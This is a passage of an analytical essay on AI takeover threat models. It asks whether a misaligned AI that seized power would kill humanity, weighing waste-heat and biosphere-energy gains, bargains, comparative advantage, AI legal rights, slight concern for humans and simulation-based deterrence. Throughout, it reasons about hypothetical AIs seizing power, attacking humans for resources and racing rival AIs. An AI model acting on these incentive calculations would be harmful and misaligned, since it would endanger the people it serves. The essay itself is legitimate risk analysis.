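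His more technical argument is that training may give an AI a goal with a hundred parts. If the AI can always do slightly better on even one of them by spending more energy, it has a reason to collect all the energy it can. An AI with modest aims might also build a more ambitious one to serve it, because that could take the least effort. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows how often real training would produce such goals.

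Some AIs might not want rapid growth, perhaps because they dislike change. Ryan Greenblatt mentions this possibility in the Redwood Research notes on takeover deaths but thinks it makes little difference. If several AIs hold power and only some want to expand, those AIs expand anyway unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them.

### Heat and light

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much this heat would warm a planet like the Earth if a technological species kept increasing its energy use. Their formula is:

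Warming = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

- *T* is the planet's average surface temperature without the extra heat, which is 288 kelvin (15°C) for the Earth.
- *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre of the planet's surface.
- *A* is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- *S* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre.

Humanity's present energy use makes *Q* about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible next to the 2.7 from greenhouse gases. The table shows how much waste heat, according to the formula, would cause three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

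| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of humanity's present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 500 |
| 12°C | Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable for humans and similar mammals | 42 | 1,000 |
| 42°C | The Earth could lose much of its water | 172 | 4,300 |

At 2% a year, the average growth rate since the Industrial Revolution, a thousandfold increase in energy use would take about 350 years. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so AI-run industry that doubled its energy use every year would get there in about ten years and reach the last row about two years later. The warming would take longer, because the formula gives the temperature after the climate has settled, and oceans heat up slowly. But the formula also ignores changes to the atmosphere that might accompany the growth, so Balbi and Lingam think it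 probably underestimates the warming.

These figures apply to fuels such as uranium, which add heat that the Earth would not otherwise have received. Solar panels on the ground mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, so in the same model, perfectly dark panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they collected. But they would also cover land. To get a thousand times humanity's present energy use, an AI would need to cover about an eighth of the Earth's surface with 100% efficient panels, or close to half of it with 25% efficient panels.

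An AI could avoid heating the Earth by moving its industry into space, where far more energy is available. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth, according to *on eating the sun*. An AI could surround the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that the Earth would then freeze.

The Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would have to radiate away the energy they used, mostly as infrared. Some of that warmth could reach the Earth, depending on where the collectors were and which way they radiated. But plants can't grow on infrared, so people would starve unless they had another source of light or food. In his comments on the same post, Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. It would also come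 sooner, since an AI would need a great deal of industry before it could enclose a star.

### How much energy the biosphere holds

Soares also argues that an AI could burn living things for fuel. He recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but warned that he had not done the calculation for years. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) contains the data needed to check his estimate for land.

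1. Life on land contains about 470 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry biomass weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, so the total is about 940 billion tonnes.
2. Land covers 29% of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, or about 148 million. That gives an average of 6.4 kilograms of dry biomass per square metre.
3. If each kilogram releases 20 megajoules when burned, as dry wood roughly does, a square metre yields about 127 megajoules.
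4. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over day and night and all latitudes. Roughly 185 of those watts reach the ground, which comes to 16 megajoules a day.
5. Dividing 127 by 16 gives a ratio of about 8.

Soares's memory was therefore close. The ratio falls to about 4 if the AI collects its sunlight above the atmosphere, and at sea, living things hold only about an hour's worth of sunlight. The AI could also burn the biosphere only once, whereas sunlight would supply the same energy every eight days.

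The energy stored in living things is tiny compared with the Sun's output. All life on Earth, including microbes deep underground, contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules if burned. The Earth is about 150 billion metres from the Sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, and 1,360 watts of sunlight pass through each square metre, so the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Sun therefore takes about 57 microseconds to give off as much energy as the biosphere holds. Bar-On and colleagues put the uncertainty in total biomass at a factor of 1.7, so the time could be between about 34 and 97 microseconds.

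Soares replies that the AI can both collect the sunlight and burn the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the AI uses to harvest it. The extra energy might let it launch its space probes slightly sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

An AI that was still confined to the Earth would value the same fuel much more highly. The biosphere holds about 34 times the energy that humanity used in 2022, which could be very useful to an AI with little industry of its own. Human bodies contain only about 0.01% of the world's living carbon, enough to supply humanity's present energy use for a day or two. Even an AI with a use for every atom would gain very little from the atoms in people. Almost all of its gain from letting people die would come from the land, sunlight and cooling that they need.

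### What sparing people would cost

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He expects most of that gain to come from avoiding delay, because keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion. He guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks that AI development as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares expect would imply a delay of hours or days.

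Suppose an AI aims to spread across the reachable universe and loses one part in five billion of it for every year it waits. Waiting a month would lose it about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Giving up the sunlight itself would be an even smaller loss in the long run, because the Sun would be only one of the billions of stars the AI might eventually use.

Greenblatt agrees that the delay would probably be under a month, and considers it very likely to be under a year. He also distinguishes three things that an AI might preserve:

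- Preserving the Earth's environment costs the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.
- Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruins the environment outside costs less.
- Scanning people's brains and running them as software might cost only about a trillionth. Greenblatt counts this as survival only for people who would accept it.

Even the shelters could use only a small share of an AI's energy. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body. If producing food, air and light took a hundred times as much, the total would be 80 terawatts, which is about four times humanity's present energy use and two ten-trillionths of the Sun's output. A commenter on his essay objects that once an AI starts dismantling the Earth, it has to make air and food, which takes a lot of resources. This is a good reason not to assume that sparing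 people would take no effort, but the effort would still be small for an AI that controlled a star.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In his essay, Yudkowsky does not dispute that an AI would give up little energy by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere for the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where *R* is the Earth's radius, while sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The AI would therefore give up R² / 4d² of its energy, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

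He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose wealth he puts at $170 billion, for $77. The two fractions are the same, but Arnault's wealth is no reason for him to hand over the money, just as the size of the solar system is no reason for an AI to leave the gap. Either might do so if they wanted the result. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make fewer than three billion of them, so any particular purchase would be unlikely.

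Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. One also thought he would be more willing to let people keep what they already had than to give them something new. Both objections depend on how Arnault feels about other people. An indifferent AI would see no difference between taking people's sunlight and declining to give them any.

Christiano claims that *b*, as defined earlier, is tiny, and Yudkowsky claims that it is above zero, so they can both be right. Christiano thinks their disagreement mainly depends on a separate question, whether an AI would care about people even slightly.

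### When sparing people costs more

The low estimates apply to a patient AI. If an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a one-month delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to achieve by about 0.08%, or one part in 1,200. That is 50 million times the patient AI's loss in the earlier illustration. Greenblatt thinks a very small wish to keep people alive might not be enough if an AI loses much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. To keep its loss below one part in a million, an AI would have to discount the future by less than about 0.0012% a year.

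Impatience also makes a takeover less likely, as in the shutdown model, and Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI is more likely to accept a deal with people. A patient AI would have the most reason to eliminate the last small risk of interference, but it would also lose the least by slowing its industry for people's sake.

Competition between AIs can greatly increase how much an AI loses by protecting people. Suppose two AIs have equal amounts of industry and each doubles it every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much industry as the other, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. It then loses everything if the larger AI can defeat it. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Going a few days faster barely increases the total resources AIs can obtain, but it could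 determine which AI gets them.

If both AIs paused for the same month, neither would lose any of its share. The danger therefore depends on whether they can agree to pause and check that the other does. Greenblatt describes the problem as a race between AIs that cannot coordinate. If Soares is right that one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead, the winner would have little competitive reason to ruin the Earth, though an indifferent winner could still do so for a small gain.

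How much an AI would give up by sparing people also depends on what it wants and how far it can travel. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth specifically into a giant data centre. The land people occupy would be a noticeable part of everything that AI wants, however many other planets are available. The same is true of an AI that never finds a practical way to leave the Earth. Farms cover about a third of the world's land, so either AI would give up a lot by leaving them alone.

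Greenblatt notes that people and organisations rarely act on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, because doing so takes effort. He considers it plausible but unlikely that AIs with a slight preference for saving people would fail to do so for this reason, even if it required very few resources.

### What people have done to other species

Human activity has reduced the numbers of many species that nobody wanted to eliminate. *Nature’s Dangerous Decline ‘Unprecedented’; Species Extinction Rates ‘Accelerating’*, from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, ranks the five largest direct causes of change in nature. From largest to smallest, they are changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation of organisms, climate change, pollution and invasive species.

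For the evidence behind this ranking, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened more than 45,000 studies and used 163 that compared at least two of the causes. Land-use change was mainly the expansion and intensification of farming, and exploitation was mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade. The difference between the two was not statistically significant overall, though land-use change ranked first on land and exploitation first at sea. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking.

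The ranking doesn't show what percentage of the losses each cause produced. Deliberate eradication is not one of the five categories, which suggests it is a minor cause of biodiversity loss. However, the review did not measure it, and some killing of unwanted predators may be counted under hunting.

The two leading causes correspond to different parts of the resource argument. A farmer who clears a forest has no use for most of the animals in it, much as an AI might have no use for the people whose climate it ruined. A fishing fleet kills fish for what they are made of. In both cases, the animals die whether or not they hindered anyone. The ant answer, which is based on how people deal with pests, leaves out these deaths.

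Ants may also be too hopeful a comparison. Humans are large mammals that breed slowly and need a lot of space, so the history of other large mammals may be a better guide. Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity contributed to the extinction of about half of the large land mammal species between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. They estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals is now about a seventh of its level before those extinctions, and that whaling and other exploitation reduced marine mammals to about a fifth of their earlier mass. The world's plants have lost roughly half their mass since before human civilisation.

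Many wild species have survived human expansion, some because they live where people have found little use for the land, and others because people decided to protect them. An AI that could use deserts, oceans and sunlight might leave much less space unused than people have.

The total mass of mammals has risen about fourfold over this period, because people and their livestock increased by more than wild mammals declined. Livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by about 14 to 1. Cattle and pigs are so numerous because people found them useful and bred them, not because people were indifferent to them and let them live.

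## Whether usefulness or a bargain would protect people

An AI that placed no value on human lives might still keep people alive, as farmers keep livestock, if it needed their work or the resources they control. People it had no use for might survive by agreeing not to obstruct it. In the earlier notation, either their usefulness or such an agreement could make *b* negative, because the AI would achieve less of its goal by killing people than by leaving them alive.

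### A bargain with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would cooperate with humans sometimes say that "we don't trade with ants". The researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops or finding leaks inside walls, and nobody can force them to do it.

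Grace estimates what it would cost to hire an ant colony. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises the pay to $5 to give them a reason to stop foraging. If meat ants take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), they move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs a day, so a colony could clean its floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. The estimate is rough, and the ants would eat 40 times the weight of the crumbs. But she thinks ants would have a much greater advantage over people in pipes and on the outsides of skyscrapers.

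Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what to do or what it would get in return, and ants may not remember a commitment for five minutes. An AI, by contrast, could communicate with people.

The most relevant bargain requires no skill from the ants. If people could tell them to leave the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, or just for their lives, both sides would gain. If poison costs $20 and honey costs $1, the householder saves $19 and the ants live. An AI could make a similar offer to people who obstruct it, and it would have no reason to kill those who reliably stopped.

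The terms of a bargain might be harsh. Ants would rather leave for nothing than die, so the householder could keep the honey and threaten to kill them. Macaques in Bali get better terms by stealing tourists' belongings and returning them for food. Tourists agree because they can't easily take their things back. To get better terms from an AI, people would need something it could not simply seize.

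The bargain also depends on the ants having somewhere to go. Once they are in the garden, the householder has little reason to break the agreement. An AI that wanted the whole surface of the Earth could not send people anywhere without giving up some of what it wanted. The bargain therefore works best where harmless people would have been fairly safe anyway. It gives people who obstruct the AI a way to become harmless, but it does not protect people whose land the AI wants.

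In a later online discussion, a commenter applied this reasoning to mosquitoes. The commenter argued that if people could make a deal with mosquitoes, supplying them with stored cattle blood would cost less than eradicating them, so even someone who cared nothing for mosquitoes would have a reason to do it. Another commenter replied that an AI would have to spend resources on killing people only once, and would then keep the space and energy they had used.

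### Four conditions for trade

A commenter on Grace's essay listed four conditions for trade with ants:

1. People can communicate with the ants cheaply.
2. The ants keep their bargains.
3. The ants can do some useful kind of work reliably.
4. People can't get the same work done with fewer resources, for example by engineering ants that eat less and accept lower pay.

The commenter expects the fourth condition to fail for humans, because some technology could use fewer resources to do anything a person does. In the film *The Matrix*, machines use people to generate electricity. The commenter's example is a version in which the machines pay people to pedal generators.

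A strong cyclist who eats 14.6 megajoules (3,500 kilocalories) of food in a day might generate 100 watts for eight hours, or 2.9 megajoules. A power station that burned the same food at 40% efficiency would generate 5.9 megajoules, twice as much. The machines would get even more energy by putting solar panels on the field where the food grew.

The fourth condition may hold for some time before it fails. Grace accepts that people will eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people. But she points out that AIs could become very powerful before they can do everything humans do, in which case people would still have some niche uses for a while.

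If people agreed to keep out of an AI's way, the AI might still be able to get the same result with less effort and fewer resources by killing them. It would compare what killing them would require with what the agreement would require, including whatever it left people to live on.

### People who would refuse the terms

Another commenter doubted that humans would meet the second condition. They guessed that 0.1% to 20% of people (8 million to 1.6 billion) would take a "leave or die" offer as an insult and devote themselves to sabotage, even against an enemy they could not defeat. The commenter would not trade with ants either if 1% of them responded by chewing through electrical wires or scattering themselves through the bed.

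The percentages are guesses, but some people would probably resist. An agreement could still be worthwhile for the AI if it reduced the number of active opponents and the AI could guard against the rest. Some people who had accepted the terms might also report saboteurs to protect the agreement. The objection is strongest if the AI can't tell saboteurs from everyone else, because it might then respond to a few people's sabotage by acting against everyone.

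### What comparative advantage guarantees

A more general argument for trade rests on comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain when each does the tasks for which it gives up less than the other would. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and hires people to maintain its servers.

Suppose the AI can find 1,000 primes or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can find one prime or make one repair. In the time the AI takes to make a repair, it could find 100 primes, while the person could find only one. Now suppose the person makes a repair in exchange for something the AI can make in the time it takes to find 40 primes, such as part of a vaccine formula. The AI then has time to find 60 more primes than if it had made the repair itself, and the person gets something they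 could not have made in an hour.

This example assumes that the AI's time is scarce. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs could copy themselves and work in parallel, so the supply of computers and energy would matter more than time. Suppose the AI can build a robot that makes 10 repairs an hour and uses 5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour, including a share of the energy that went into building it. Each repair takes the robot 0.5 kWh, so the AI won't give a person more than that to do one. A person who makes eight repairs a day would get at most 4 kWh. A day's food contains about 2.9 kWh, and if producing it takes ten times as much energy, the person needs 29 kWh. Both sides still gain from the trade, but the person gets only about a seventh of the energy needed to produce their food.

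The theory also compares trade only with being left alone, not with theft. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Covering that area with 20%-efficient solar panels would produce about 1,800 kWh a day, more than 400 times what the AI could save by using the person's labour. An AI that had not expanded beyond the Earth could therefore gain far more by taking the land than by employing the person who lived off it.

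The economist Noah Smith, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argues that human labour could stay valuable because AIs would have much better uses for their time. But people could struggle to afford food if they had to outbid AIs for the electricity and land needed to produce it.

### Horses, cattle and bees

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and roughly 3 million by 1960. New technology at first made horses more useful, because railways needed them to carry goods to and from stations. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over the work that railways had left to horses. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Owners sent many to slaughter and bred fewer. The population fell by about 5% a year on average. Lower breeding alone could produce that rate of decline, because these animals rarely live beyond 30.

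Americans now keep several million horses, mostly for riding and sport. Their numbers recovered partly because people enjoy having them, which protects horses in a different way than usefulness does.

Tractors also replaced oxen in rich countries, but the world still has more than a billion cattle because people want beef and milk. Their usefulness doesn't protect individual animals. Farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before they are three years old, though cattle can live for about 20 years, and cull dairy cows when their yields fall. The usefulness of cattle also didn't save their wild ancestor, the aurochs, the last of which died in 1627.

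Beekeeping is closer to the trade Grace describes, because the bees get hives and farmers get pollination that machines can't yet provide cheaply. But beekeepers set the terms. They take honey and replace it with sugar syrup, move hives between crops, and kill queens whose colonies are sick or uncooperative. Even so, the number of American colonies fell from 6 million in 1947 to about 2.5 million. Wild bees have declined too, and Oklahoma had lost half of its 1949 bumblebee species by 2013.

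Kiel Brennan-Marquez is more hopeful. He argues in an essay that animal species with conflicting interests usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other, and that a misaligned AI would probably treat people in one of these ways. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk near their young, for example, and the wolves leave the young alone. Researchers suspect that the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys and that the monkeys get protection from other predators.

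Brennan-Marquez argues that a more capable AI would find it easier to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to destroy them, so greater ability is no reason to expect more catastrophes. He adds that an AI might keep people because they could become useful later. He accepts that this might be domestication, but he does not consider that a catastrophe if people live well.

One weakness of this argument is that greater ability also makes it easier to replace the weaker party, as when humans replaced horses with machines. Counting present relationships between species also leaves out those that ended in extinction. An AI that preserved people only to keep its options open could keep a few thousand instead of eight billion. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference can be destructive and gives the plants and animals of cleared rainforests as an example.

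### Making trade worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights so that they have more to gain from trade than from war. Under present law, AIs can't own property or enforce contracts, and the companies that own them can switch them off. The paper models the resulting conflict with the payoffs below, listing the AI's payoff first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
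|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI gets more by attacking whatever humans do, and humans get more by attacking whatever the AI does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A peace treaty would not solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

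However, courts can enforce ordinary contracts. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack. The threat of fines would also deter AIs that had property to lose. Even people with nothing to sell might be safer if AIs wanted to preserve courts that also punished violence against people.

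Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But the groups in these studies could not cheaply replace each other with machines.

The calculation leaves out discounting. If the AI discounts future trades heavily enough, even an endless series of them would be worth too little, although the paper says discounting would simply mean that more trades were needed. If *g* is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *g*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *g* is above 0.9994. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 a year would need at least 17 such trades every year. AIs and humans might make billions of trades, so the proposal could still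 work, but only if the yearly gains were large enough compared with what the AI could seize.

Contract rights also don't guarantee peace. If humans attack, the AI still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%.

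Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome depends on trade having no fixed end date. If both sides know when the AI will stop needing people, each expects an attack by then and has a reason to strike first. They also concede that their proposal would not protect people once they had nothing to offer. But they think that point could come later than many expect, because human hands may remain better at some delicate tasks, and AIs trained on human writing might prefer people to do certain jobs.

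### Taxing people or replacing them

An AI that no government could punish might profit from people without trading fairly. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that such an AI would often take only part of what people produce, because taking everything would remove their incentive to produce more, and taking too much would drive them away if they could move to a rival AI's territory. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the AI or escape it, and the AI is too impatient to care about future production.

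The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Taking everything brings the AI 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxing people brings 30 in every period. The last row adds an option that Thompson's model leaves out, in which the AI uses up 100 to replace people with machines and gets 50 in every period, including the first.

| The AI's choice | Total value if *g* = 0.5 | Total value if *g* = 0.9 |
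|---|---|---|
| Take everything | 110 | 190 |
| Tax people | 60 | 300 |
| Replace people with machines | 0 | 400 |

If the AI cannot replace people with machines, the impatient AI takes everything and the patient AI taxes people, as Thompson predicts. If it can, the patient AI replaces them, because it values the future enough to justify building the machines. Patience therefore protects people only while their production is worth more to the AI than another use of the same land and energy.

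Thompson assumes that comparative advantage would keep human production valuable. He treats a self-sufficient AI separately and suggests that people might pay it to reduce the harm it causes as a side effect. But he doesn't explain what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

### Before and after AIs need human labour

While AIs depend on human labour, they have Clark's reason not to destroy humanity, but they might not need everyone. Suppose an AI needs 500 million people to run its power stations, mines and factories and to grow the workers' food. It would have reason to keep those workers alive, and probably their families if it needed a new generation. It would have much less reason to keep the other billions alive, though killing them might cause the workers to revolt.

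The people an AI needs may also be the ones best able to obstruct it. For example, a technician who can cut off a data centre's power may be the only person able to repair the supply. The AI might then prefer to pay or watch the technician rather than kill them. Someone who can neither help nor obstruct the AI has no such value to it.

Workers could use this period to bargain. Thompson points out that an AI can't steal what people haven't produced yet, so workers could refuse to make more than they need to live on unless the AI paid in advance. This would work only if enough workers refused together. A worker who accepted good pay to build robots might gain personally but weaken everyone's bargaining position.

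Once AIs could do all the work themselves, people would have very little they could threaten to withhold. They could still offer to keep out of the way, but a self-interested AI would give up no more for that than it would lose by removing them. It might have promised earlier to protect its former workers, but it would have no selfish reason to keep that promise unless breaking it would harm the AI, for example by losing it the trust of other AIs.

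## Whether slight concern for people would be enough

An AI that needed nothing from people and feared no punishment might still spare them if it cared even slightly about their survival, because once it was secure, killing everyone would gain it very little. Christiano makes this argument in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us*.

He equates a trillionth of humanity's resources with $100 a year, which is about one cent for every 800,000 people. He says most people and societies would give up far more than that for all sorts of aims, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A billionth would be only $100,000 a year. If killing everyone increased an AI's resources by no more than a billionth, the AI would not have to care much about people to spare them.

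Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault's $77 doesn't contradict this. Later in the same essay, he explains that he was answering only the claim that an AI would leave people alone because the solar system is large.

### Where a preference for people might come from

Christiano thinks AIs will probably not have simple, coherent preferences, because the processes that form preferences are messy. An AI might care slightly about people because they created it or it has dealt with them. He knows of no intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

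His argument is stronger if an AI has many unrelated preferences. Suppose it picks up 1,000 minor preferences during training, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a wish for existing people to live. The chance that at least one is such a wish is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance for each preference is one in a million, the chance of at least one falls to about 0.1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

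Humans are the main evidence for the higher figure. Most people are slightly kind to weaker strangers and to other species, even though natural selection wasn't directed at producing that kindness. *Niceness is unnatural* links human caring to social conditions in which people can often tell who really cares about them, and those who don't care do less well as a result. Developers also reject AIs that seem callous, but they can't yet reliably tell whether a model cares or has only learned to sound as if it does. Training may therefore reward the appearance of caring as much as caring itself.

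Christiano points out that an AI could also slightly dislike people. An indifferent AI would already kill people for a small gain, so a slight dislike would change nothing there. It would matter where killing people set the AI back a little, for example because hunting down harmless people in remote places takes effort. A slight dislike therefore threatens people whom an indifferent AI would leave alone.

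Greenblatt suggests in the Redwood Research notes that an AI might come to want something done to humans because they feature so heavily in its training. He thinks this is unlikely to lead an AI to kill them, because on reflection it would probably prefer something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive. But a wish for those same people to survive is just as specific, so the AI might also drop that wish on reflection.

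### Concern of the wrong kind

Soares believes that making a very capable AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book. An AI might value "free people getting what they want" and interpret those words in a way that nobody would choose. They give seven examples:

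- It grants every wish, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart and grants them limited wishes, with which most of them ruin their minds or lives.
- It satisfies people's spite and vengefulness along with their better desires.
- It governs them by the values of the 2020s for ever.
- It lets them change, but only in directions that it prefers.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms.
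- It replaces everyone with a digital copy and leaves the copies to be ruled by whichever of them first masters their simulated world.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these seven scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. People survive in four of them, under conditions that many would hate. The list is better evidence that slight concern could produce a terrible future than that it would fail to keep people alive. Supporters of Christiano's argument also reply that an AI trying to help people would notice if they hated its plans, and could then leave them alone.

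An AI that cared slightly about people might still replace them. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he would not say that people had survived if the AI built an improved imitation of them. Similarly, he expects people who protect wild places to want to change them too, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. The If Anyone Builds It page adds that even conservation-minded people might, if they could, rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony.

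In Christiano's argument, the AI weighs people's survival against a tiny gain in resources. An AI that wanted human-like beings in general would instead weigh the people now alive against others it could support with the same land and energy. If it valued present humanity at 1 and an edited population of the same size at 3, it would gain by replacing people no matter how many planets it already had, because it would prefer edited people on every one.

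An AI that cared about particular people would not exchange them for beings it liked better, just as someone who loves a disobedient dog would not swap it for a better-behaved one. A commenter on Soares's post thinks that AIs shaped by human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave them alone because they already existed, as it would a planet of octopus people.

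### How much slight concern would buy

A reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that counts each death as −1 and each star it uses for its own purposes as +1,000. This AI would give up at most 8 million stars to save all 8 billion people, so it would leave them the Sun. The reader assumes that it would also slow its industry to save them, but the delay could lose it far more than 8 million stars. Suppose it could reach 10 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, and a month's delay lost it one part in 60 billion of the total, as in the earlier illustration. It would lose about 17 billion stars, some 2,000 times the most it would give up to save everyone, so it would let them die.

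Critics argue that caring slightly about something does not imply spending a small share of one's resources on it. An AI might give up a billionth of whatever it had for people's sake, or it might place a small, fixed value on them that larger gains easily outweigh. Christiano's argument works only if the AI has the first kind of concern. His supporters reply that they mean the first kind, and that humans often show it. Few people would kill everyone on a distant planet to gain a galaxy, but an AI that simply added up the value of everything it could build might do so.

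An AI might also be willing to save people but never get round to it, as Greenblatt warned. A company with revenue of $100 billion wouldn't hold a meeting about $100, which is a billionth of that revenue. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion may be better at acting on such small priorities, and planning would take them less effort. They would still have to make their plans before the Earth became unlivable.

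### Expansion and conflict

Greenblatt argues that an extremely slight desire to keep people alive could prevent most deaths from industrial expansion, but probably not killings that help an AI win or keep power. Preventing those killings might require people's survival to be one of the AI's main aims. The table applies his point to the gains from killing people in the earlier examples, where the numbers were invented.

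| Reason for killing people | Gain as a share of the AI's goal | If their survival is worth a billionth of the goal | If it is worth a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a month's delay (patient AI) | 1 in 60 billion | Spares them | Spares them |
| No longer guarding them (strong AI) | 9 in a million | Kills them | Spares them |
| Avoiding a month's delay (impatient AI) | 1 in 1,200 | Kills them | Spares them |
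| No longer guarding them (weak AI) | 1 in 4 | Kills them | Kills them |

Christiano also thinks humans are more likely to die because AIs fight each other, or because a weak AI struggles to take over, than because an AI is completely indifferent to them. Slight concern for people would not outweigh an advantage that could decide who won.

Slight concern for people could still affect how many died. An AI choosing between two equally effective plans would pick the one that killed fewer people, and once it had won, it would have a reason to stop killing. Some people might then survive an attack that an indifferent AI would continue until nobody was left.

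According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AIs that even slightly endorsed human welfare might leave people alive and living well on fairly modest resources, but permanently without power. The post places the remaining risk of extinction in the transitional period, when an AI has the most to gain from killing people.

### Payment by other powerful beings

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt treats this as a second source of restraint. The AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in return for humans it had kept alive. It might also act on rewards it only expects, from beings it can never contact. In this kind of exchange, called acausal trade, each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

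*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes one way to give an unaligned AI a reason to spare humans. Suppose humans build a safe superintelligence and their descendants come to control much of the universe. They simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a simulated AI takes over and commits itself to leaving its humans unharmed, the descendants give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on.

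An AI that had taken over the real Earth could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Suppose that sparing people loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. If *p* is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should spare them when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9%. The AI would have to commit to this policy before it became capable enough to find out which world it was in. If sparing people also delayed its expansion, it would lose much more than one planet, and the descendants would have to offer a larger reward.

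Matolcsi quotes several objections from Soares, who sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans and suspects that humanity's success or failure is already close to settled. If success required 75 coin tosses to go the right way, it would happen in fewer than one in 10²² possible futures, and the survivors would hardly have enough resources to buy a single star for everyone in the other futures. They might also prefer to use those resources for themselves. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that low. He adds that only a few people would need to contribute, and that he intends to be one of them.

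The reader who proposed the star example thinks aliens would help only if they regretted humanity's absence so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people have in mind when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone. Their bodies would still be dead. Greenblatt himself says it isn't obvious that an AI would care about any of these payments. The payments would also come from beings nobody has observed, so they are a weak reason to expect people to survive.

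### Species that people could do without

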